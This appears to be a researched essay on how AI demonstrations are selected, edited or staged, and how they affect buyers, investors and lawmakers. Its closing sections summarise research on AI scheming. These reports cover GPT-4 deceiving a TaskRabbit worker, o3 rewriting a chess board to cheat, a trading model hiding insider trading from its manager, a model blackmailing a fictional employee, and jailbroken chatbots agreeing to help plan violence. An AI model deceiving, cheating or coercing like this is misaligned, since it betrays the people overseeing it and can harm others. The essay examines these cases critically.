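The dispute affects what the discovery shows about AI, but not whether the enzymes exist. If the agents found the system with little guidance, they can do what a specialist team did, which is impressive even if the team did it first. If biologists at Anthropic told the agents roughly where to look, the agents mainly saved them searching. And if the idea somehow came from Copenhagen, the announcement is poor evidence that Claude can make discoveries. Anthropic's denial makes the last explanation less likely, but a complete, dated record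 of the agents' instructions would help to choose between the other two.

The announcement also describes only one search. A biologist deciding whether to pay for 950 agents would want to know how many other searches found nothing, or found something experts already knew. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do, so it was too early to tell whether even this search had produced anything useful.

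### Difficult patients and ordinary ones

When an AI competes with people in a test, the choice of cases affects both sides. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosing illness. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives results for two kinds of case.

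| Cases | AI system correct | Doctors correct | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

A headline writer who picks the first row can report that the AI was more than twice as accurate as doctors. In the second row, it was 1.7 times as accurate. The ratio fell mostly because the doctors did 11 points better on the more typical cases, while the AI did three points worse.

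Journals tend to publish unusual or instructive cases, so the first row describes patients whom most doctors rarely see. If one in twenty patients at a hospital were that difficult and the rest were like the emergency cases, the expected difference would be about 34 points, very close to the second row. Generalists also normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist, but the doctors in the study had to make the diagnosis themselves, with only reference materials to help them on the hard cases.

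The AI still wins by a large margin in the second row. But the doctors got fewer than half of even these cases right, which suggests that the cases were harder than a normal day's work or the simulation was an awkward way for people to practise medicine. Microsoft published both rows, so readers can see how much the choice of cases matters. If it had tested only the journal cases, the headline would have exaggerated the AI's advantage with most patients, even if every number in the study was accurate.

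### Twenty-four satisfied customers

Companies often rely on praise from customers to show how well a model does business work. Anthropic's page introducing Claude Opus 5 quotes 24 customers who had used the model before its release, and all 24 are favourable. That would be impressive if only 24 customers had tried the model, but if 500 had, Anthropic would have needed to please only about one in twenty to fill the page.

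The customers know their own work well, and several report measurements. One found that the model was nine percentage points more accurate on hard financial-modelling tasks and took 60% less time. But none says how many tasks its figures are based on. For example, the workflow company Zapier says that earlier models failed at a task that involved finding customers who might leave and alerting the right staff, and that Opus 5 "hit 100%", but it doesn't say how many attempts this covers.

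The choice of comparison matters too. Fourteen of the 24 quotations compare Opus 5 only with other Claude models, usually its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These comparisons help existing users decide whether to upgrade, but they don't help another company's customers decide whether to switch. Only four quotations rank Opus 5 above every model the quoted customer had tried or every model on a leaderboard. Lovable, which sells a tool for building apps, reports a 22% improvement over the older Opus 4.7, and comparing with an older model will usually make the gain look bigger.

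Many of the customers also have something to sell. Lovable and the programming tool Cursor build products on models like Claude, so praising the model also promotes their own products. The praise may still be accurate, since a company that relies on a model has good reason to test it carefully before adopting it. But the company has much less reason to say publicly that a new version disappointed its engineers.

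Anthropic's examples have a similar weakness. The company reports that Opus 5 repeatedly rebuilt the machine part, while no competing model managed it in five attempts. The number of attempts is helpful, but five is too few to show that a rival can't do the task. A model that succeeds 13% of the time has about an even chance of failing five times in a row.

A buyer would learn more from a benchmark of professional work, or from a customer who published every task in a trial, including those where the old model did better. Two of the quotations come close to what a buyer needs because they are about reliability rather than the best result. Lovable found "far less variance run to run", and the financial-modelling customer saw a much higher "performance floor", but neither gave a number for the floor.

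Anthropic does admit on the same page that Opus 5 still has important limitations on long, autonomous research tasks and trails the company's Mythos 5 model in biology and offensive hacking. These admissions appear in the safety passages, where a weakness is reassuring because it makes the model less dangerous.

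## When does a selective demonstration become a deceptive one?

A demonstration becomes deceptive when it gives viewers a false belief about what they are watching, and that belief could affect decisions such as whether to buy a phone or invest in a company. Selection alone often doesn't create such a belief. In Wally Smith's vacuum-cleaner example, the householder knows that the salesman picked the patch of carpet.

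A demonstrator can choose a flattering task, hide failed attempts, hide human help or editing, or show a product that does not exist. With a flattering task or hidden failures, the AI did do what viewers see, and they can misjudge only how often it would succeed again. Hidden help or editing also misleads them about what the AI did. If the product doesn't exist, the AI did nothing that viewers see. These practices are listed roughly from least to most harmful, but hiding 499 failures can mislead people more than hiding a small edit.

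### Devin's job on Upwork

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an AI agent for programming. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, "and it could do those too!" In one video, Devin gets a computer-vision model running and writes a report on the results.

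A month later, 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* described what the video left out. The client had wanted detailed instructions for running the model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job description, which did not include that request, and told it to figure the job out. Devin therefore did work the client hadn't asked for. It also fixed an error in a file it had created itself. Devin took many hours, while the host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs did the job the client wanted in about 30 minutes.

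The words "road damage" were visible in the video's search box, so Cognition had probably searched for a job that suited Devin. 80 Level rightly points out that this is not unusual in promotional material. Shortening the job description was worse, because viewers thought Devin was doing what a client had asked for.

Wu also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. Readers who got that far could work out that Devin failed on about six problems in seven.

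In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the research company Answer.AI report giving Devin 20 tasks from their own work. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. The two earliest successes were transferring data into a spreadsheet and building a tracker for the positions of planets. If the team had stopped there, it could have truthfully posted two successes and no failures. Only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded.

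The 15% success rate is close to Cognition's own 13.86%, but this is partly luck, because three successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI uses heavily but most companies don't. Readers can allow for this because Husain and colleagues list every task and explain each verdict.

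Eighteen months after the launch, Cognition described Devin as "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", a more modest claim than Wu's. Devin has very probably improved since then. Amplifying, a site that tracks AI programming tools, found that developers accepted 70.4% of the changes Devin proposed to public software projects over eight weeks in the autumn of 2026. That figure isn't comparable with Answer.AI's 15%, because users have learned which tasks to give Devin, and a task it fails to complete may never lead to a proposed change.

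### The footage cut from "Air Head"

In early 2024 OpenAI let a few film-makers try Sora, its unreleased video generator. Shy Kids, a production company in Toronto, used it to make "Air Head", a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who ran post-production, told fxguide (*Actually using SORA*, 2024) that the team had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as it used.

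The film contains about a minute and a half of footage, so a ratio of 300 to 1 implies seven and a half hours of generated video. But Cederberg, who admitted to being bad at maths, also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each. Even 999 clips of 20 seconds would make a ratio of only about 220 to 1, so 300 to 1 is probably too high. The unused footage also wasn't all bad, since an editor who takes three seconds from a good 20-second clip leaves 17 seconds unused.

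The team also changed the footage it kept. Sora couldn't keep the balloon the same from shot to shot. It sometimes added a face or made the balloon the wrong colour, so the team removed the faces and corrected the colour. The team also sped up clips that had come out in slow motion, raised the resolution, and created one camera movement by cropping a taller picture. Cederberg supplied the character's voice.

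Tom's Guide's *Remember the ballon head Sora video* complained of an earlier implication that the clips were unedited Sora output. The film-makers themselves were open about their methods. In their behind-the-scenes video, covered in DIYPhotography's *Sora AI isn't a 'magic trick'*, the director Walter Woodman called Sora "very much a slot machine". In No Film School's *How Good is Sora Actually?*, the film-makers mentioned a big collection of "horrifying visuals" from the project.

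"Air Head" deceived nobody as a short film, because audiences expect film-makers to edit and discard footage. It is less clear whether it was deceptive as an advertisement for Sora, since someone hoping to make a film in an afternoon needed to know that this one had taken three professionals up to two weeks.

### Google's conversation with Gemini

Google's video "Hands-on with Gemini", from December 2023, appears to show a person talking with the AI model Gemini while it watches through a camera. Gemini identifies what a toy duck is made of only after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. It follows a ball hidden under moving cups. When the person puts down a world map and asks for a game idea, Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries from clues.

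Gemini did not hear or watch any of this. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google used still images and typed prompts. Google told Gemini in one prompt that the duck squeaked, and in another where the ball was before the cups moved. Google's staff also explained the rules of the map game to Gemini and gave it examples of a right and a wrong answer.

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" at a conference held by Fortune (2023), and said Google had disclosed that it shortened parts. This defence is hard to accept for the map game, because the request viewers hear leaves out the rules Gemini received.

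Google disclosed its methods, but in places where few viewers would look. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, a caption at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout". Viewers who clicked "more" under the video could read that Google had also reduced the delay before Gemini's replies, and follow a link to a blog post explaining how it made the video. The opening caption may have made the deception worse, because admitting to a small edit seems to rule out larger ones.

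The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own watchdog, then opened an inquiry. Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only with the blog post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). NAD did not rule on whether the video was misleading, so the law firm Davis+Gilbert went further than NAD when it later summarised the case as one where a video "overstated actual abilities".

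### The Siri that buyers couldn't use

In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of its assistant Siri that could use personal information. In Apple's example, a user asks about their mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri finds the answers in the user's emails and messages. Apple advertised these features widely, including in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey, and launched the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025 Apple delayed the features, and it later withdrew the advertisements.

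In *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*, Nover cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. People who watch a preview at a software developers' conference know that the product may change or arrive late, but those who see an advertisement for a phone already in the shops expect the phone to do what the advertisement shows. PhilSTAR L!fe's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026) reports that NAD concluded Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now".

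Buyers sued, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) reports that owners who make a claim will get $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* estimates that about 36 million owners are eligible, so the settlement costs Apple about $7 per eligible owner. Apple admitted no fault, said the claims had no merit, and said it had settled "to stay focused" on its products.

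Owners have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reports that the judge will hold the final approval hearing on 24 February 2027. Apple announced the rebuilt assistant in June 2026 and planned to release it in September, two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale.

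### A demo that people could break

In April 2025 Microsoft released an AI-generated version of Quake II, a shooting game from 1997, and let anyone play it in a web browser. An AI model, rather than an ordinary game program, generated each picture in response to the player's key presses.

Players found the faults within minutes. Enemies were blurry, and the model retained only 0.9 seconds of play, so a player could look at the floor for a second, look up and find that an enemy had vanished. Microsoft had listed these weaknesses when it released the demo. If it had released only a well-chosen ten-second clip, viewers might have thought the model could replace a game engine.

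The Quake II demo was also more informative than a link to a finished game such as Willison's Tree Appreciator, which gives everyone the same successful result. Microsoft's model generated new output each time someone played, so players saw its typical output as well as its best. The demo was still selective, because Microsoft had chosen the game and limited it to part of one level.

### Shaving sandpaper on television

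The best-known American ruling on staged demonstrations concerns commercials for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. An announcer claimed that the cream could soften even sandpaper, and a razor appeared to clear a strip of it in one stroke. The advertisers had actually used plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking and looked like plain coloured paper on television.

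In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the US Supreme Court found that the commercials claimed that the cream could shave sandpaper, that someone had proved this by experiment, and that viewers were seeing the proof for themselves. Even if the cream could shave sandpaper, viewers were not seeing it happen, and the Court ruled that this deception mattered to buyers. It did not object to props that weren't presented as proof, such as mashed potato used in place of ice cream that would melt under studio lights.

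Justice John Harlan disagreed. He thought advertisers could choose how to film a product as long as it could really do what viewers saw on the screen. Google's defence of the Gemini video is close to Harlan's view. Under the majority's reasoning, the video would be a problem even if Gemini could have held such a conversation live, because viewers believed they were watching a live one.

### What the law covers

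The law is strictest about products that don't exist and hidden human help. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the rate of automation was effectively zero, and workers overseas made the purchases by hand.

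Apple also faces a separate lawsuit of this kind from shareholders, who allege that its claims about Siri inflated the share price. In May 2026 Apple was still trying to have the case dismissed. The Next Web considers it the more serious threat, partly because it could force Apple to reveal what its executives knew.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against a company if a claim is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2024 it announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC said the tool was right only 53% of the time on general writing.

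In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). But the FTC had accused Rytr of helping users write fake reviews, not of exaggerating what its AI could do, so the reversal has little bearing on misleading demonstrations.

Hidden failures are harder to challenge in court, because companies don't usually have to volunteer bad news. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that under the main rule against misleading statements, investors can sue over half-truths but not over silence alone. The Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who says only that they had dessert. By that reasoning, a company that posts one successful video without comment is probably safe. If it adds that its agent "can do" such jobs, knowing that the agent usually fails,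 its statement is closer to a half-truth.

Advertising rules are stricter when a customer describes an unusually good result. Under the FTC's guidelines, the advertiser needs evidence that other customers can expect similar results, or must clearly state what they can expect. An AI company that advertises a customer's best result could therefore have to disclose something about typical results.

It is nearly always legal for a company to choose a task that makes its model look good. For example, a company may show its model making a racing game without mentioning how well it prepares tax returns, provided it doesn't suggest that the model is equally good at both.

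British and European rules make similar distinctions. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading actions and misleading omissions, and since April 2025 the competition regulator has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. National authorities enforce similar bans under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Both laws apply to AI videos as they do to other advertising. The EU's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated material, but such a label doesn't show how much of a film people repaired. When Apple settled in the US, The Next Web listed action by European consumer authorities as an open question.

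These laws mostly apply to businesses, so a hobbyist who posts the best of 50 games and isn't paid to promote the model faces little legal risk. Enforcement against businesses is also patchy. NAD can recommend changes but can't fine anyone, and the law firm Katten counts only one NAD decision from 2025 that directly examined the technical evidence for an "AI-powered" claim.

### What an informative demo would disclose

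Demonstrators could make selection much less misleading by publishing six things, and people and companies have already published each of them at least once.

| Disclosure | What a viewer can learn from it | Who has given it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt | How much of the solution the user supplied | Willison for Tree Appreciator, Shumer for Claude of Duty |
| Number of attempts | How often the model succeeds | Anthropic for faster web pages (39 of 40), OpenAI for about 4,000 mathematics problems |
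| Cost and time | Whether the viewer could afford to do the same | Van Gilst for a sheepdog game (about €20 and 45 minutes) |
| Human edits | How much of the result is the model's work | Shy Kids for "Air Head", after its release |
| Full transcript | Whether a person stepped in along the way | Willison for Tree Appreciator |
| Working link | Whether the result holds up in use | Willison for Tree Appreciator, Microsoft for Quake II |

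The position of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Showing the words "still images and typed prompts" on screen throughout Google's video would have prevented most of the misunderstanding. The blog post contained the same information and much more, but it helped only the people who opened it.

An AI lab can have good reasons to withhold some of these things. A prompt may contain methods that took months to develop. A transcript may reveal a customer's private data, or reasoning that competitors could use to train their own models. A public link to an unreleased model uses expensive computing power and lets people misuse the model, which would be dangerous if the demonstration involved hacking.

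The number of attempts is less sensitive but can be hard to define. A lab would have to decide whether to count a run that an engineer stopped after a minute, or one by last week's version of the model. Its lawyers may also prefer to give no number, because being vague can carry less legal risk than trying to be precise. Courts usually treat vague praise such as "astonishing" as sales talk, but a regulator can check a claimed success rate of 90% and penalise the company if it is wrong.

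A lab could avoid most of these difficulties, without revealing secrets, by adding a caption such as "best of about 20 attempts, colours corrected by hand". The remaining obstacle is commercial, because many viewers don't treat a missing count as a bad sign, though they should. The first lab to admit to 19 failures may therefore look worse than a competitor that had 50 and didn't mention them.

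## How have demonstrations shaped public, investor and policy judgements?

The best evidence that an AI demonstration changed people's decisions comes from the stock market. Shares in several game companies fell sharply in January 2026, the day after Google released a tool that generates playable worlds. Officials who have watched demonstrations say they were impressed or frightened, but they were also hearing about AI from many other people. Hardly any causal evidence exists for the general public, because surveys mostly measure what people expect of AI, not what shaped their views.

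A demonstration can lead people to overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. After watching an AI build a shooting game overnight, one person might assume it could also do a company's accounts, while another might decide that AI is for making toys and never try it on the accounts.

### What do people expect from AI?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one from February and March and one from June and July. Together they covered 13 areas that AI might affect. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good effects than bad, by 57% to 16%. For the creative arts, 22% expected good effects and 43% expected bad ones.

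Americans don't seem to think of AI as just a toy. Their hopes are highest for medicine, which is hard to show in a short clip, and much lower for the arts, which include most of the games, pictures and videos used to show off AI. But people's expectations about AI's effect on the world can differ from their view of its abilities. An illustrator who thinks AI draws superbly may expect it to be terrible for the arts for that reason.

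Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 72% expected it to be good for medical research, compared with 52% of light users and 31% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may have persuaded the heavy users, or people with high hopes may use it more. Exposure alone doesn't seem to make people optimistic. In the same survey, 89% of adults under 30 had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 68% of those aged 65 and over. Yet only 43% of the younger group expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 63% of the older group.

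Many people can also judge AI from their own experience. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs use them at work. Someone whose chatbot got a train time wrong can weigh that error against a clip of an impressive AI-made game. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. This concern isn't the same as a low opinion of AI's abilities, since people can worry about a technology because it works.

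*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs about AI's ability. In a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, and use it for them more often than they predict. When the task was to think of another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, although almost nobody had said they would. Habit probably explains this better than anything people saw in a demonstration.

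Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, describes wide gaps between how experts and the public expect AI to affect employment, the economy and health care. But both groups expect AI to harm elections and personal relationships, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*. The comparison is already old. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, traces it to a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, in which the experts were more optimistic about nearly every subject.

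AI has improved a great deal since then. The Decoder (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. Most people who don't program would not notice this improvement. The scores don't show whether the experts or the public are right about jobs, because a model can become excellent at fixing bugs and still make employment worse. People who work on AI also have personal reasons to be hopeful about it.

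Stanford HAI found that people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most optimistic about AI, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical. Demonstrations probably explain little of this difference, since much the same clips circulate in all these places.

American opinion on data centres has changed quickly. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. The second survey ended on 19 July, before the August wave of AI-made games and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so it doesn't measure reactions to either.

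### Casual users and heavy users

In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested that people disagree about AI partly because they use different models. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his argument. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers its silly mistakes. The other uses the strongest models for professional programming, mathematics or research, where Karpathy thought progress that year had been massive.

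AI's silly mistakes are often used as demonstrations too. Karpathy mentioned Instagram videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode fumbles very easy questions. People presumably post these because they are funny, just as others post games because they are impressive. Few viewers would guess that the model was old. Willison points out that the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and that people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. Such a video could be genuine and still give viewers an idea of AI that was two years out of date. In experiments, bizarre failures have put people off a chatbot whose answers were mostly good.

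Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved so fast at programming. A computer can automatically check whether code passes its tests, so developers can train a model by rewarding code that works, whereas essays are much harder to score. Business customers also value programming highly, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to it.

A browser game is made of code, so it shows casual users some of what the strongest models do best. This could correct the impression left by the voice mode videos, but it could also lead some viewers to overestimate the model if they assume it has become equally good at writing speeches. Karpathy's idea comes from his own observations, not a survey, and Annenberg's figures can't test it because they group people by how often they use AI, not by which model they use.

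### Game shares after Project Genie

On 29 January 2026, Google released Project Genie, a tool that turns a text or image prompt into an interactive, "playable" world (Sherwood News, *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer*). Only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which cost $125 a month in the US, could use it. The next day, investors sold shares in game companies, and prices fell. *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model* (Kachwala, 2026) reported the falls that afternoon, and *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool* (Peters) reported them at the close.

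| Company | Business | Fall by the afternoon | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-Two Interactive | *Grand Theft Auto* and other games | 10% | 7.9% |
| Roblox | Online gaming platform | over 12% | 13.2% |
| Unity Software | Software for building games | 21% | 24.2% |

(Peters gives 24.2% as the largest of the day's falls, which was almost certainly Unity's.)

An investor who thought Project Genie could already replace Unity's software was mistaken, because a commercial game needs rules, goals and a lot of adjustment as well as a world to walk around.

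Selling could still have been sensible. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so a tool can lower the value of a game engine's maker without replacing the engine today. Suppose investors had been certain that Unity would carry on as before, and now thought it would either do that or become worthless. A 24% fall would mean that they put the chance of it becoming worthless at 24%. That would be a large change of mind after one product launch, but it wouldn't mean they thought the games industry was finished.

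The sizes of the falls suggest that investors considered which companies were most exposed. Unity sells software for building game worlds, a job Project Genie seemed to automate. Take-Two owns a famous series that a world generator can't easily replace, and its shares fell least. Alternatively, Unity's shares may swing more than Take-Two's in any bad week.

Google's launch very probably caused much of the fall. The evidence is stronger than for the rise in IBM's shares after it showed its checkers program in 1956, because here several companies in the same business fell together within a day. It is harder to separate the effect of the clips from that of the written news. Some investors may have sold because the clips looked impressive, while others may have sold because a company as rich as Google had entered the market, and would have done the same after a press release with no pictures.

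The shares did not recover quickly. Sherwood News reported that repeated sell-offs over the following weeks cut game companies' value by billions of dollars, even as analysts and executives argued that AI was less of a threat than investors feared. Executives would probably have said this whether or not it was true. The industry also had older problems. Axios mentions waves of layoffs after a hiring boom during the pandemic, and studios looking for ways to cut costs. Later falls in share prices are harder to attribute to Project Genie than earlier ones.

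By August, language models that wrote browser games as code looked like a bigger threat than Project Genie. They didn't need Genie or Unity's engine. Matt Shumer, who made the best known of these games, told Axios that a small team might eventually build something as big as *Grand Theft Auto VI* by directing AI agents. If that happens, the investors who sold in January will have been right to sell, though not because of anything they saw in Project Genie.

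### What President Biden saw

In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science and technology adviser, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to a *Wired* article that Ben's Bites republished. They asked for an explanation of a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey that a first grader could follow, a Supreme Court brief, a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen, and a picture of Biden's dog in the Oval Office (Business Insider, 2024). Prabhakar remembers Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

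Most of these tasks were toys, but Biden took AI seriously. Prabhakar told TIME (*Arati Prabhakar*, 2024) that Biden immediately asked how people would use AI, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. In October 2023 he signed a sweeping executive order on AI, which, TIME wrote, "might not have happened" without her.

This is a journalist's judgement, and it is hard to test because Biden was exposed to many other influences. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, reports that the president's council of science advisers met him privately about AI in early April, within weeks of the laptop demonstration. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, describe months of meetings with the cabinet, scientists, technology executives and civil society groups. Biden also thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media.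 One weekend he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a murderous AI, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said it gave Biden plenty more to worry about. The European Union had already been working on its own AI law for more than two years, and the demonstration played no part in that work.

The evidence is stronger that fabricated images and sounds influenced one part of the order. Reed said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, along with some bad AI poetry, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation. In a recording broadcast by WKAR (2024), Biden himself recalled watching a fake video of himself and wondering, "when the hell did I say that?" Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of such fakes led Biden to make labelling a priority, and the order told the Commerce Department to issue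 guidance on labels and watermarks for AI-generated material.

This link is more convincing because the policy fits what Biden saw. He would have had less reason to ask for watermarks if he had only watched ChatGPT write a song. But fake recordings were already a widespread worry, and the order could have addressed them even if Biden had never seen a fake of his dog.

### Exhibitions for Congress

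Campaigners and researchers have since taken demonstrations to legislators. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes a February 2025 event in a House office building, where research groups from 14 universities showed Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff what could go wrong with recent AI systems. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* covers two of the exhibits, on automated phone scams and deception by AI models. The Center, which campaigns for AI safety laws, was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

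There was no obvious effect of that kind. Fourteen months later, *Politico* still described federal AI regulation as slow-moving, in an article that the House Homeland Security Committee republished as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The article covers a closed-door demonstration in April 2026, where counterterrorism researchers let House members question chatbots that lacked the usual safeguards. An ordinary chatbot refused to help plan violence, but an altered one agreed.

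The same researchers, from a university centre called NCITE, returned in September to repeat the demonstration for the whole of Congress. Pedro Allende, a senior government science official, said that "seeing is believing" and that members of Congress had no substitute for typing the question themselves (NCITE, 2026).

The demonstration was careful in some ways. Visitors typed their own questions, so the researchers could not pick only the ones that worked, and visitors could compare the answers with the ordinary chatbot's. They could see that the altered models did not refuse, but few could tell whether the answers were correct, or whether a criminal would learn anything from them that wasn't easy to find elsewhere. The committee's chairman was struck that an answer came in under three seconds, though speed does not show that an answer is correct.

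The demonstration taught Representative Don Bacon that such models existed. Another member, Andy Ogles, was most struck by how easy they were to obtain. They could have learned both facts from a sheet of paper, though Allende may be right that fewer people would have paid attention to it.

Legislators are much better judges of a copy of their own voice. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the group CivAI made "strikingly accurate" clones of legislator Lowenthal's voice and image. Lowenthal called the presentation a wake-up call and concluded that regulation was falling far behind. The clones were good evidence that AI can copy a person's voice and image, but they couldn't show whether regulation was falling behind, because that depended on how existing law treated fraud and impersonation.

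Other demonstrations for Congress are cheerful. Congressional App Challenge's *See how Congress is actually learning AI* invites lawmakers to meet hundreds of students who have built apps to solve problems in their districts, and contrasts this with the warnings of "AI doomers". A member who met only the students would form a very different idea of AI from one who met only the counterterrorism researchers, even if every exhibit at both events was genuine.

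There is very little evidence that any of these events changed policy. Almost all of it is what people said just afterwards, often to reporters or for the organisers' own websites. None of these accounts compares lawmakers who attended with similar ones who stayed away, and those already worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. Lawmakers also hear from voters, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively.

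### What can one alarming case prove?

People who demonstrate AI's dangers also select their examples, but they look for failures. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised this habit in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such moments without calculating how many would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

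One of their AI examples comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and had pretended to be a blind person. The *New York Times* later used the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model because it couldn't do so itself. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether the researcher had also encouraged the lie.

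Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. In one study they discuss, OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 74% of its chess games by rewriting the board position, while DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%, a difference that a clip of either model cheating would not show.

The usual reply is that one real case can prove that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model acting as a share trader used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers made no claim about how likely this was in practice, and called their single example an "existence proof". The logic is sound, since one genuine deception is enough to refute a company's claim that its model never deceives anyone.

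Rare failures can also matter more than rare successes. Someone who wants a browser game needs a model that usually works, but a regulator may have to worry about a failure that happens once in a million conversations. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, that failure will happen about 100 times a day.

This argument holds only if the circumstances of the demonstration also arise in ordinary use. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair. The researchers had written the story to put strong pressure on the model and leave it no other way to reach its goal. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail in such a story, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a normal office.

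If a person supplied the crucial step, as may have happened with TaskRabbit, a demonstration doesn't even prove that the model could have managed alone. Researchers often state such limits, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that other people still cite the work as firmer evidence than it is.

### Testing by governments

Governments can require evidence beyond the demonstrations that companies and campaigners choose to show them. Biden's order, for example, required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, although the companies still ran the tests themselves.

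A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, can run its own benchmarks and treat rival models alike. It can also employ specialists to judge answers that a visiting politician can't. These specialists could compare answers from chatbots without safeguards with what people find without AI, to estimate how much danger the chatbots add.

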